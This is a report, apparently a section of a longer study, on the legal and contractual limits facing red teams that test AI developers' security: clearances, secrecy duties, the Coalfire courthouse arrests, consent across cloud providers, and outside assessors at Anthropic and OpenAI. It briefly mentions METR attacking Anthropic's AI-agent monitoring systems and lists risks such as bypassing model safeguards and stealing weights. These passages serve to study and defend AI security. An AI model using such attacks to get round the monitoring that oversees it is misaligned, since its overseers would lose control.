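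The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees the vetting of contractors' staff. DCSA's *FAQs* list a person's loyalty, character, trustworthiness and reliability as the basis for a clearance decision, but do not list technical skill.

A facility clearance is the equivalent finding about a company. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the company must be organised under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager and two security officials must hold clearances. The company must also be free of foreign ownership or influence that officials consider incompatible with the national interest. These conditions would be awkward for a firm like Irregular, which had most of its staff in Israel in 2025. People who aren't US citizens can get only a rare, limited authorisation, which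 excludes Top Secret and intelligence information.

To read classified information, a private tester needs a personal clearance, a cleared employer, a signed secrecy agreement and a need-to-know. Need-to-know means that whoever holds the information has decided that the tester requires it for work essential to a classified contract or programme. A former NSA operator with a current Top Secret clearance therefore isn't entitled to see the NSA's exploits while testing a private company.

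### Why an AI developer can't have its testers cleared

An AI developer with no classified contract and no clearance of its own can't sponsor the firm it hires to attack its network for Top Secret clearances. Only a government contracting office or a contractor that already has a clearance can do that. The firm can't apply for its own facility clearance, and its employees can't apply for personal ones.

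A testing company needs more than a willing agency's sponsorship to get a clearance. DCSA's *Submitting a Sponsorship Request External* explains that DCSA also checks whether the company has a legitimate need for classified information to perform a classified contract. An ordinary private test creates no such need, because testers can attack a commercial network without classified information.

The firm also could not get its staff cleared in advance and wait for suitable work. Part 117 forbids companies to build up a "cache of cleared employees", and DCSA tells company security officers to cut the number of clearances whenever they can. This makes sense for the government, since every additional cleared person is another possible source of leaks. But it means a developer can't pay extra to have the government vet the firm's testers.

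A developer with a classified contract could sponsor a testing firm as its subcontractor, although the firm would have to request its own employees' clearances. The subcontract would also have to serve the government contract. If the developer runs a model for the military on a classified network, a test of that network could qualify. A test of the commercial data centre where it trains its next model probably wouldn't.

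Part 117 provides one other route, through the Department of Homeland Security. The department can clear people at private organisations and share classified information with them to help protect critical infrastructure. An AI developer that the department accepted as a partner might learn which methods a foreign state was using against similar companies. But the programme's purpose is to share information about threats, and approval under it doesn't count as a facility clearance.

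In Britain, individuals also can't apply for vetting themselves and need a sponsor with a government requirement. The two main levels for secret work are Security Check, for regular access to Secret material, and Developed Vetting, for regular access to Top Secret material. A contractor that keeps Secret material on its own premises also needs a facility clearance. A London developer could hire former GCHQ staff, but it couldn't have them vetted again just for its own reassurance.

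### What happens when an operator leaves

Operators who leave government attend a debriefing and lose their access to classified information. Their eligibility stays on record, according to the U.S. Army, so a new employer with a suitable contract may be able to restore their access without restarting the clearance process. A former operator who says "I still have my clearance" may therefore mean only that they would be cleared quickly if someone sponsored them.

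ClearanceJobs' *Could Veterans Soon Have Five Years to Return to Cleared Work* (2026), a trade-press article, reported in July that eligibility generally remains current for two years after someone leaves cleared work. The government was moving towards three years for everyone and studying five for veterans. The ClearanceJobs Blog describes the newer rules as if they already applied. Under those rules, people who have been away for less than three years can return after a fresh questionnaire and fingerprints, while those away for between three and five years also need selected further checks. Because the two accounts disagree about how much has changed, a firm that wants to rehire someone after thirty months should ask DCSA which rule applies.

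The government keeps checking people while they hold clearances. DCSA describes automated record searches and an updated questionnaire every five years. Those checks stop once a person leaves cleared work, so a former clearance is evidence to a client that investigators were satisfied up to a certain date. It doesn't cover debts, grievances or foreign contacts the tester has acquired since, and even a current clearance doesn't guarantee loyalty.

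### A duty of secrecy with no end date

People must sign a secrecy agreement with the government before they get access to classified information. The standard agreement does not expire. Intelligence agencies may also require signers to submit their writing for review before publication. The leading case on that requirement is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980).

Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and signed a promise not to publish anything about the agency or intelligence activities without its approval. He later published a book about the CIA in South Vietnam without submitting the manuscript. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still held that Snepp had breached the agency's trust, because the CIA should have had the chance to review the manuscript first, and ordered that the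 profits go to the government. Snepp had already received about $60,000 in advances.

The majority reasoned that former officers can't always tell what is harmful. An agency that knows other facts may see that a detail one person thinks innocent could expose a source. Taking the profits also spared the government from proving damage in open court, which might have revealed more secrets. Three justices dissented, arguing that no statute, contract term or common-law rule authorised the penalty, and that a book without secrets hadn't harmed the interest the agreement was supposed to protect.

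The majority in Snepp v. United States said that if the CIA and Snepp had failed to agree on changes, the CIA would have had to ask a court to block publication. But the author must still submit the work for review first, which is a burden for testers, who build their reputations through conference talks and published research. A former CIA officer who wants to give a talk on how intelligence services break into networks may have to submit it even if every example comes from newspapers.

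It is less clear whether secrecy agreements cover a confidential report to a client, since nobody publishes it. Snepp's case was about a book. But when he left the CIA in 1976, Snepp signed a promise "never" to reveal classified information or unpublished information about intelligence, and it would be hard to argue that telling a client doesn't count as revealing it. Agreements differ between agencies, so testers need to check their own.

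Britain relies more directly on criminal law. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a former member of GCHQ commits an offence by disclosing, without lawful authority, any information about security or intelligence obtained through the job. Prosecutors don't have to show that the disclosure caused harm. The United States also has criminal penalties for some disclosures, but *Snepp* was unusual because the government won without alleging that any secret had come out.

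### Foreign clients and exported tools

Former intelligence staff also face limits on whom they may work for. Section 3073a of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title applies to people who held posts their agency designated as especially sensitive, including contractors and military personnel on assignment. They may never do national-security, intelligence, military or internal-security work for the governments of China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Syria. The ban lasts 30 months for every other foreign government. An agency head can waive either ban for up to five years and renew the waiver. A deliberate violation carries up to five years in prison.

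An American developer owned by private investors falls outside these limits, but the law covers foreign governments, including allies, and companies that they control or mainly finance. If a Gulf state's investment fund paid for most of an AI company, a recent NSA operator would need advice before testing the company's defences for a security purpose. The same operator might need a waiver to do security work for a British government body.

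The 30-month ban covers only people who were in a designated post on or after 15 March 2022, and the permanent ban started later, so an operator who left in 2016 is subject to neither, but still has a duty of secrecy. The Department of Energy's *Reporting Requirements for Former DOE-IN Employees* requires people the law covers to report foreign-government work even after they no longer need a waiver. Some military personnel also face separate constitutional limits on foreign pay, according to the Intelligence Community's directive on the subject.

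| After leaving a sensitive US intelligence post | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Access to classified information | Ends on departure |
| Eligibility that a new sponsor can easily revive | Generally two years, moving towards three |
| Ban on security work for most foreign governments | 30 months, unless waived |
| Ban on security work for the six named governments | Permanent, unless waived |
| Duty to report security work for any foreign government | No end date |
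| Duty to keep classified information secret | No end date |

Export controls depend on the tool and where it goes, so they apply equally to testers who never worked for a government. Since 2022 the US Commerce Department has controlled exports of systems and software specially designed to create, deliver or command intrusion software, which is roughly code that gets past a computer's protections to take data or change how the machine behaves. A licence exception covers many exports to friendly countries, but not if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission, so the client's written consent is useful evidence for the firm.

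Export controls pose few problems for a firm that uses its own tools on servers in the United States with an all-American team. They can apply if the firm sends an attack platform to colleagues testing a data centre abroad. Giving controlled source code or technical know-how to a foreign colleague inside the United States can also count as an export. Reporting flaws to the people who must fix them is much less restricted, because the controls on intrusion know-how exclude vulnerability disclosure.

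Military technology has stricter rules. Part 117 defines defence services to include helping foreign persons develop, test or use items on the US munitions list. Classified information about those items counts as controlled technical data. Even without copying a file, a former operator who helped a foreign client rebuild a military hacking tool could therefore break both export law and a secrecy agreement.

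### A weakness the tester already knows about

The hardest case for a private team is when a former operator recognises a flaw from her classified work. Suppose a tester left a US agency's hacking unit three years ago. Her firm has no facility clearance, and its client is an AI developer with no classified contract. During a test, she sees that the servers holding the model weights are controlled by a particular remote-management program. She knows from her agency work that the program has a flaw that lets an outsider log in without a password. The flaw is still secret, and the agency may still be using it.

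The tester has no copy of the agency's exploit, but she could probably write a new one from memory. She still can't use the flaw it relies on, because under Part 117 information stays classified when someone restates it or puts it into a new form. Part 117 binds cleared companies, and hers isn't one, but her personal secrecy agreement covers the same information. Running the exploit would also expose the flaw to the client's monitoring software, where uncleared staff could study it.

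She can't explain it to her team leader either, even if he worked at the same agency and his clearance is current, because without a classified contract he has no need-to-know. Even a hint is risky. If a former agency hacker tells a colleague to spend another day on one particular program, the colleague has learned a good part of the secret. She must stay silent even if the press publishes it, since leaked information remains classified until the government declassifies it.

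The report can include everything the test showed. The servers holding the weights all trust one program, and any competent tester would call that dangerous and advise the client to restrict access to the program. That advice might even block the secret attack. But the tester can't write that the program has an unfixed flaw, or urge the client to replace it when nothing in the test notes supports such drastic advice. A sensible check, though not a legal rule, is whether a colleague who had never worked in government could have written the same sentence from the same notes.

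An uncleared colleague might also find the flaw without the former operator's help. Under Part 117, a company's own discovery can be classified only if it incorporates classified information that the company already had access to, and the government owns or controls at least part of the discovery. A flaw that the colleague finds by studying a commercial product should meet neither condition, so the firm could report it to the client and to the program's maker. AI models make such a find more likely, since a firm can have them search every important program on the network. But the discovery has to be independent, and the firm would struggle to show that it was if the former operator suggested the search or wrote the model's instructions with the answer in mind.

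She should therefore stay out of that part of the test, but withdrawing can itself give the secret away. If she works on every system except one program, her colleagues will guess why. It would be safer to hand over a whole area, such as all remote management, and for the firm to have a standing rule that people can step aside without giving reasons. If the firm's contract promises to report every vulnerability known to any member of the team, a former operator may be unable to keep that promise.

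A former operator could ask her old agency what she is free to say. But if she describes the problem in full, the agency learns which program guards the client's model weights, and the client may have hired a private firm to keep such details from the government. She can ask in general terms without naming the client, although a vague question will probably get a cautious answer.

The client may receive a report that omits its most dangerous weakness, with no sign that someone on the team saw it. The tester isn't being dishonest, but a firm can't promise its clients the full benefit of its staff's government experience, and the withheld part may be exactly what a foreign state would use.

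### If an agency sponsors the test

Suppose a US agency decides that the developer's weights matter to national security and pays the same firm to test them under a classified contract. The agency sponsors the firm for a facility clearance, and the firm then requests clearances for the staff who need them. Because of her three-year absence, the tester may need further checks before she regains access. The agency also tells the firm in writing which information is classified.

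| Action | Private test with no sponsor | Test under a classified contract |
|---|---|---|
| Attack through the secret flaw | Not allowed | Allowed if the agency that controls the information approves |
| Discuss it with a teammate | Not allowed | Allowed if the teammate has clearance and needs to know |
| Describe it in the client's ordinary report | Not allowed | Not allowed unless the government declassifies it and approves its release |
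| Describe it in a classified annex | Not allowed | Allowed, for readers with clearance and a need to know |
| Recommend defences that the test notes support | Allowed | Usually allowed, after any review that the contract requires |

A security clearance alone does not allow a private tester to use a classified flaw she learned about in a former government job. Someone with authority over the flaw must also decide that the test requires it. If she learned about it at the NSA and another agency is paying for the test, that agency may have no power to let her use it, and the NSA could refuse in order to protect the method.

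Delivering the result is also difficult. Part 117 encourages companies to put a small amount of secret material in a separate classified annex, so that the rest of a report can circulate normally. But the developer's engineers can't read the annex without clearances, and the company can't keep it without approved storage, which a facility clearance doesn't include. Foreign engineers usually couldn't read it at all, even if they maintain the affected servers. The most useful outcome might be a short unclassified instruction, such as an order to disconnect the program by Friday, which the developer would have to follow without knowing why.

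Sponsorship also changes whom the testers work for. In a private test, the developer decides who sees the findings. Under a classified contract, the agency sets the terms, owns the material it supplies and can require its approval before anyone publishes even unclassified information about the work. The developer could negotiate limits on what the agency learns about its network, much as CBEST removes technical details before a bank shares its results. But the agency would be paying for the test to learn how secure the weights are. Gaining some of an agency's secret knowledge this way therefore brings back much of the trust problem that the developer hired a private team to avoid.

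### What to ask a firm that offers cleared testers

A company may not use its facility clearance in advertising, though it may advertise jobs that require a personal clearance. Clients therefore tend to hear about the staff's government careers instead. They need to ask when each tester last had access to classified information, whether anyone has checked the tester since, and whether the firm needs the clearances for this contract or its staff got them for a different customer.

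A recent Top Secret investigation looks into a person's life in ways that a private employer would struggle to match, so a developer that can't run such checks might reasonably prefer testers who have passed one. Cleared people can also attend secret threat briefings if the government invites them. If a developer's security chief learned at a briefing that a foreign intelligence service was bribing data-centre technicians, the chief couldn't tell uncleared testers, but might persuade the government to release a version they could use.

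A client shouldn't pay extra in the hope that a firm will use classified tools. A firm that has such tools for a government contract can't use them on a commercial job, and it must normally return government material when the contract ends unless it has permission to keep copies. A tester who offers to use an agency's exploit on a private client's network is offering to commit a serious breach of secrecy, and the client should find another firm.

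## The Coalfire arrests in Iowa and the limits of a client's permission

A private tester's legal protection comes mostly from the client's permission, which covers only what the client has the power to allow. In 2019 two employees of Coalfire Labs, a security firm in Colorado, went to jail because an Iowa sheriff thought their client had no right to let them into a courthouse. An AI developer that keeps its model weights in rented data centres could put its testers in a similar position.

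### What Iowa's courts agreed to

The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired Coalfire to test its security in 2015 and again in 2019. The two testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, later sued over their arrest. Their side's account of the 2019 contract is in *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026). The rules of engagement allowed "physical attacks", including lockpicking, at three locations, one of them the Dallas County Courthouse, but the testers had to avoid significant damage, such as broken windows. The courts didn't want local police or guards to know about the test in advance, so court officials signed a letter of authorisation for the testers to show anyone who stopped them.

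According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020), the contract also let the testers impersonate staff and follow employees through doors, but not force doors open or subvert alarms. If a contract allows lockpicking but bans forcing doors open, people can disagree about whether it allows testers to slip a latch with a tool.

The two sides also disagreed about the hours. In their filing, the testers interpreted "during the day and evening" as 6pm to 6am Mountain Time, and *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) says the client specifically asked for covert entry after hours. After the arrests, court officials said they had not meant to authorise break-ins or entry outside business hours, according to *Lawsuit over 'authorized' courthouse burglary bounces back to state court* (Kauffman, 2023).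 A law firm that the courts hired to investigate found the contract ambiguous and the supervision poor, but found no deception by either side (Associated Press, 2019).

Events earlier that week support the testers' side. They got into the Judicial Branch's own building in Des Moines and left a business card. A state trooper who came across them checked their authorisation and let them carry on, and a court employee congratulated them the next morning.

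### From "good to go" to jail

Shortly after midnight on 11 September, the testers found a courthouse door in Dallas County unlocked. They closed it so they could test the lock, then tripped the latch with a notched plastic cutting board, according to CyberScoop's *The long-lasting consequences of Coalfire's Iowa pentest fiasco* (2020). An alarm went off, and they waited for the police.

The filing's account of the next half hour is based on police video. The first officer arrived at about 12:31. At 12:40 the testers came downstairs with their hands raised, then handed over the letter. A sergeant phoned Andrew Shirley, one of the officials who had signed it, and Shirley confirmed that the testers had a right to be there. At 12:54 a deputy told them they could leave.

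Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived two minutes later and told the testers that the courthouse belonged to the county, not the courts. He decided to jail them after less than a minute with them, and his deputies arrested them at 1:04. Leonard didn't speak to any state official until 1:46, when he called Shirley from the jail. The testers spent about 20 hours there, and their bonds rose from $5,000 to $50,000 each.

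Leonard had other objections besides ownership. KrebsOnSecurity quotes an account by the journalist Dan Goodin in which the sheriff considered the tool a way of forcing the door and said the men had tried to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denied. One contact on the letter didn't answer the phone, and another doubted that the men had permission for physical intrusions. If both accounts are right, a third contact told the police that the men did have permission.

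The men faced charges of third-degree burglary and possessing burglary tools. Burglary in Iowa requires intent to commit a felony, an assault or a theft inside, which is hard to prove against people under contract to write a report. In October prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass, which depends mainly on whether the right person gave permission. They dropped the case on 30 January 2020.

### Who could let the testers in

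Dallas County argued that the state court administrator had no authority to let anyone into a courthouse the county owned. Shirley had told the sheriff that the courts had offices in the building. According to the Associated Press, the investigators saw merit in both arguments. The courts seemed to control security in the areas they oversaw, but it was unclear whether their authority extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers to the rest of the building, which anyone breaking in from the street has to cross first.

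The testers sued the county and the sheriff. In 2023 a federal judge, Stephen Locher, was inclined to agree that the Judicial Branch could control access to courthouses, but found it unclear whether the branch could do so independently of officials such as the sheriff. Officials are generally liable for damages under federal civil-rights law only if they violate a clearly established right. Locher ruled that the testers had no clearly established right "not to be arrested in these circumstances" and sent their other claims, including false arrest, back to a state court.

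The county settled in January 2026, and its side agreed to pay the two men $600,000 to drop their lawsuit, according to a statement by their lawyer, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026). The testers say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised. The sum suggests that the county saw a real risk of losing, but a settlement doesn't decide any point of law, so it left open who could authorise a break-in at a county courthouse.

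The letter failed because it was only evidence of permission. It persuaded the sergeant, who accepted the signers' authority, but it couldn't bind the sheriff, who thought they had none. Police can arrest someone on probable cause and leave the dispute to a court, which in this case took more than six years.

Both testers' careers also suffered. CyberScoop reported in 2020 that DeMercurio's application for a security clearance seemed to have stalled, and that Wynn had stopped doing physical tests because he feared police would find the burglary allegation. A firm that relies on weak permission can therefore lose the staff it most needs for government work.

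Chris Nickerson, who runs another testing firm, blamed Coalfire's poor planning and contract management. Its chief executive, Tom McAndrew, conceded that the company hadn't understood that the state owned some things and the county others. The client was careless too. According to the Associated Press, the investigators thought the greatest problem was that court administrators and Coalfire had not considered the effect on the counties, which provide security for their courthouses. But I think Nickerson is mostly right, because a testing firm deals with permission on every job, while this client had bought such a test twice in four years.

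### Whose permission counts on a computer

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding one's permitted access. It doesn't define authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court treated access as something a person either has or doesn't have. It ruled that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database. The case didn't settle who can authorise access when two companies have a claim to the same machine.

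*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), from the federal appeals court that covers California, comes closer. Power Ventures ran a website that collected people's Facebook data with their permission. Facebook told the company to stop and tried to block it, but Power Ventures continued. The court held that the users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had refused. A developer that rents whole servers has a stronger claim to control them than a Facebook user has over Facebook's computers. But if the cloud provider orders the testers off, a letter from the developer may not protect them.

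Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors, who handled the Iowa case.

Under Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, access to computer material is unauthorised if the person isn't entitled to control that access and doesn't have consent from someone who is. The basic offence requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised, so a tester who honestly relied on a client's letter would have a good defence to that charge, at least until the real owner objected.

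Critics have long faulted the British Act for lacking a defence for researchers who look for flaws in the public interest. The government began a review in 2021, and in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said it was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who follow set safeguards. Such a defence would matter most to people who examine systems without permission. Contract testers already have the client's consent, so they would benefit mainly if a test accidentally reached someone else's machine.

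That can happen through a small mistake, such as the invented company name that led Irregular's AI agents into real organisations. McAndrew told KrebsOnSecurity that Coalfire typically accepted a security chief's word on which internet addresses to test, and that the arrests had made the company ask when a lawyer should review such permission. An engineer should also check who uses each address on the day of the test, because cloud providers reassign them.

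### Intercepted messages, entry and deception

Permission to enter a computer doesn't automatically cover reading the messages that pass through it. US federal law generally allows interception if one party to the communication consents, but California requires consent from everyone in a confidential conversation. A tester who plants a microphone in a San Francisco meeting room could need permission from each speaker, including visitors. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 makes unlawful interception a crime but exempts people who intercept messages on a private network with the consent of whoever controls it. Employees may still have privacy claims. A cautious team opens only a message planted for the test and records that it could have read the rest of the mailbox.

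The right to enter a building depends on property law, so the person who controls a network may have no authority to let testers into the building that houses it. A tenant, for example, may be able to let a tester into its own office but not into the lobby, the loading dock or the room where the building's cables come in.

An employer can authorise testers to deceive its staff, for example by sending them false emails or posing as repair workers on its premises. It can't authorise them to pose as federal agents and act in that role, which is a crime in the United States. Nor can it let them trick a phone company into handing over an employee's call records, which a separate federal law prohibits. Staff who fall for a trick may feel humiliated, so a sensible contract keeps their names out of the report.

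### Testing a developer that rents its data centres

Suppose a developer keeps its weights on a cloud provider's servers. The provider leases the building from a property company, and a third company supplies the guards. If the developer's chief executive signs a letter allowing testers to steal a dummy copy of the weights by any route, that letter covers only part of the likely attack.

| What the testers attack | Who needs to agree | What the developer's permission leaves out |
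|---|---|---|
| The developer's accounts and rented servers | The developer, within the cloud provider's testing rules | Other customers' data |
| The software that manages and separates rented servers | The cloud provider | Nearly all of it |
| The data-centre building | The landlord, the provider and the guards' employer | Shared areas and other tenants' rooms |
| Chips and software in use | Whoever owns the equipment, subject to the supplier's licence | The supplier's factories, code and update servers |
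| The developer's staff | The developer, for work accounts, devices and premises | Homes, personal phones and private accounts |

Large cloud providers publish rules that let customers test many of their own rented systems, sometimes without asking first. Those rules typically exclude other customers' systems and attacks that flood a service with traffic. The most serious attack on rented servers breaks out of the customer's space into the underlying software, which the provider controls, so testers would need a separate agreement with the provider to attempt it.

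Chip and software suppliers are less of an obstacle if the testers examine equipment the client already has. Licences may still forbid taking the software apart, and US copyright law restricts breaking digital locks, with exemptions for some security research. A state might instead corrupt an update before the supplier sends it out, as Russia did in the SolarWinds operation. To imitate this, the testers would need consent from the supplier and from any other customers who might receive the update. They can test most of the effect by planting a harmless fake update on the client's own machines.

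If the data centre is in another country, the testers also need a local lawyer to check the permissions.

Every extra consent adds people who know about the test. If eight outside organisations must agree, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of leaking the test to the defenders, there is about a 66 percent chance that it stays secret (0.95 to the power of 8). A developer can reduce this risk by writing permission into its leases and supply contracts years in advance, without dates, and then telling one named person at each company shortly before a test. This would work like CBEST's control group, extended to suppliers.

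### Methods that no client can authorise

A foreign intelligence service might bribe a technician at the cloud provider. The developer can't authorise testers to do that, because the technician owes loyalty to a different employer. Commercial-bribery laws in states such as New York and California depend partly on whether the employer consented, so a developer might lawfully arrange a fake bribe for one of its own staff. The provider would have to arrange any such test of its technician. Even then, the test could damage trust, and a technician who accepted the fake bribe might be dismissed.

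An employee's home is also outside the client's control. A spy could break into a researcher's home router, wait for a work laptop to connect, and try to reach the company through it. The developer may own the laptop but not the router, and the researcher's family use the same network. The researcher could agree to a test, but would then know about it, and might find it hard to refuse an employer. A better method is to rent a flat, install the same kind of router and laptop, and attack those.

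No signed authorization makes it legal for testers to blackmail an employee with a real secret, threaten a relative, or secretly tap a public telephone network. Testers can still study what might follow such a crime by asking a volunteer to act as if a foreign service had coerced her, giving her normal access, and seeing how much she could copy before anyone noticed. This doesn't test whether she would have given in to coercion, which may be what the developer most wants to know.

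An agency has more legal room than a private firm, but for third-party targets such as cloud providers, that advantage is smaller in an invited test than in real espionage. The US hacking law exempts "lawfully authorized" intelligence activity but doesn't itself provide that authority. British agencies can get warrants to interfere with equipment. To test a company at home, an agency would generally need consent or some other legal power, and it would be odd to seek a warrant against a cloud provider just to help one of its customers.

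### Indemnities, insurance and the police

A contract can set out who pays if the client had no right to authorise a test, but it can't give the client that right. The testing firm should ask the client to state that it can authorise testing of each target, and to promise to pay for the testers' legal defence if it was wrong. Such a promise to cover someone else's losses is called an indemnity, and the cloud provider may also want one against damage from the test. Indemnities can't keep testers from being arrested or jailed, and courts may refuse to enforce them for deliberate crimes.

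An indemnity is also worth little if the client can't pay or can't be sued. Diaz says the legislature had given Iowa's Judicial Branch immunity, so the testers could not hold their client accountable in court.

Insurance can pay for accidents. If a test stopped a computing cluster for three days, at a cost of $2 million a day, the $6 million loss would exceed a $5 million policy. Policies often exclude deliberate or criminal acts, and a break-in is deliberate even when the client wants it. The insurer should therefore see the rules of engagement and confirm in writing that it covers the planned methods, including physical entry.

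The Iowa letter needed better contacts. Everyone listed on such a letter should have read and agreed to the permitted methods and promised to answer the phone throughout the test. For a rented data centre, the list should include someone from the landlord and someone from the cloud provider, because a police officer will reasonably ask who owns the building.

Telling the police in advance may tip off the guards. But officers who haven't been told may mistake the testers for burglars and draw their weapons, and Iowa lawmakers complained that the tests had endangered both. One compromise is to give a senior officer the dates, the testers' photographs and a number to call, without telling the patrols or the building's guards. McAndrew said Coalfire would probably insist on notifying law enforcement before testing public bodies.

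A month after the arrests, Iowa's chief justice, Mark Cady, ordered that a lawyer review every testing contract and that court administrators consult sheriffs and other local officials. The new policy also required precise terms for what testers may and may not do, according to Raccoon Valley Radio. Those rules deal with most of what went wrong in Dallas County. But Cady also banned physical break-ins and any entry outside business hours, so testers can no longer check what a burglar could do in an empty courthouse at night.

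## Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI, and who sees the findings

A developer that hires a private red team to keep an agency out of its network has to trust the firm to keep the findings from the agency and to report them honestly even though the developer is paying it. Contracts between developers and red teams are mostly secret, but in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published some of the terms on which they give other outsiders access.

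These outsiders assess models and safety practices. They are not teams of former spies, and nobody hired them to steal model weights. The closest any of them has come to a red-team exercise is probably a three-week test in which one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses for security and for monitoring its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A red team can borrow the newer agreements' terms on what the outsiders may see, what the developer may remove from their reports, and who pays.

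### METR's access at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that METR had begun to receive such access by mid-October and would publish its results. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators moved into the company and that Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they use company equipment in a company workspace and that Anthropic can make them redact certain sensitive findings.

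In November, METR published a large assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included some fifteen interviews with employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

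Anthropic had no veto over METR's conclusions, but it could redact the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

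A red team's report would need even heavier cuts, because its evidence would show how to break in. Outsiders would have to take most of it on trust, so they need some other sign that the firm will contradict its client. METR has given such signs. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) describes what METR's access added. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more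 informative.

METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews of an earlier Anthropic risk report, with an appendix on the differences. Readers could see how METR's opinion changed as Anthropic revised the report. A red team could similarly keep the draft it wrote before the client commented, so that a board or regulator could see what changed.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke whatever power METR has, and that METR's staff are too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. METR's November reports weaken the suspicion that these ties would keep it quiet, but Gyges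 is right about its authority. METR can publicly disagree with Anthropic, but it can't make the company fix anything, as a bank supervisor could.

### Narrower access at OpenAI

OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

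In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

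| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks for the November assessment | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records and approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
| What the developer can remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
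| What the assessor can disclose about the limits | That redactions took place, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

The rule barring Transluce from publishing results about internal models would be a poor one to copy for red teams. A developer's most valuable weights may belong to a model it hasn't released, so a red team under the same rule might be unable to publish findings about the most likely target. The agreement partly remedies this by letting Transluce give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and take disputes over access or redaction to that committee.

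Apollo also can't publish what it learned by talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This restriction matters less to a red team, which can test what employees tell it. If an engineer says that nobody monitors a backup server, the team can copy a harmless file from the server and see whether anyone notices.

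OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay is sensible for security findings because the client needs time to fix the vulnerability, but the contract should set an end date so that a slow repair doesn't become a reason to keep the finding secret indefinitely.

Apollo has already used its right to speak about limits on its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to this right an essential part of the pilot. Less than three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the work and might have left Apollo unable to reach a definite answer. A red team usually has no such right if its client removes the important servers from the scope halfway through a test. It should ask for the right to disclose such limits, at least to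 the client's board.

### RUSI's framework for access

Every assessor a developer lets in gives spies another place to steal from. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research organisation, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out to classify these risks. They held three workshops and drew on 39 experts, including staff of AI developers and testing firms. They list seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists when it should have ended. They use a matrix to rate each risk for six kinds of access, which range from putting questions to a model to accessing its internal workings and the computers it runs on. They assign each protective measure to the developer,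 the evaluator or both.

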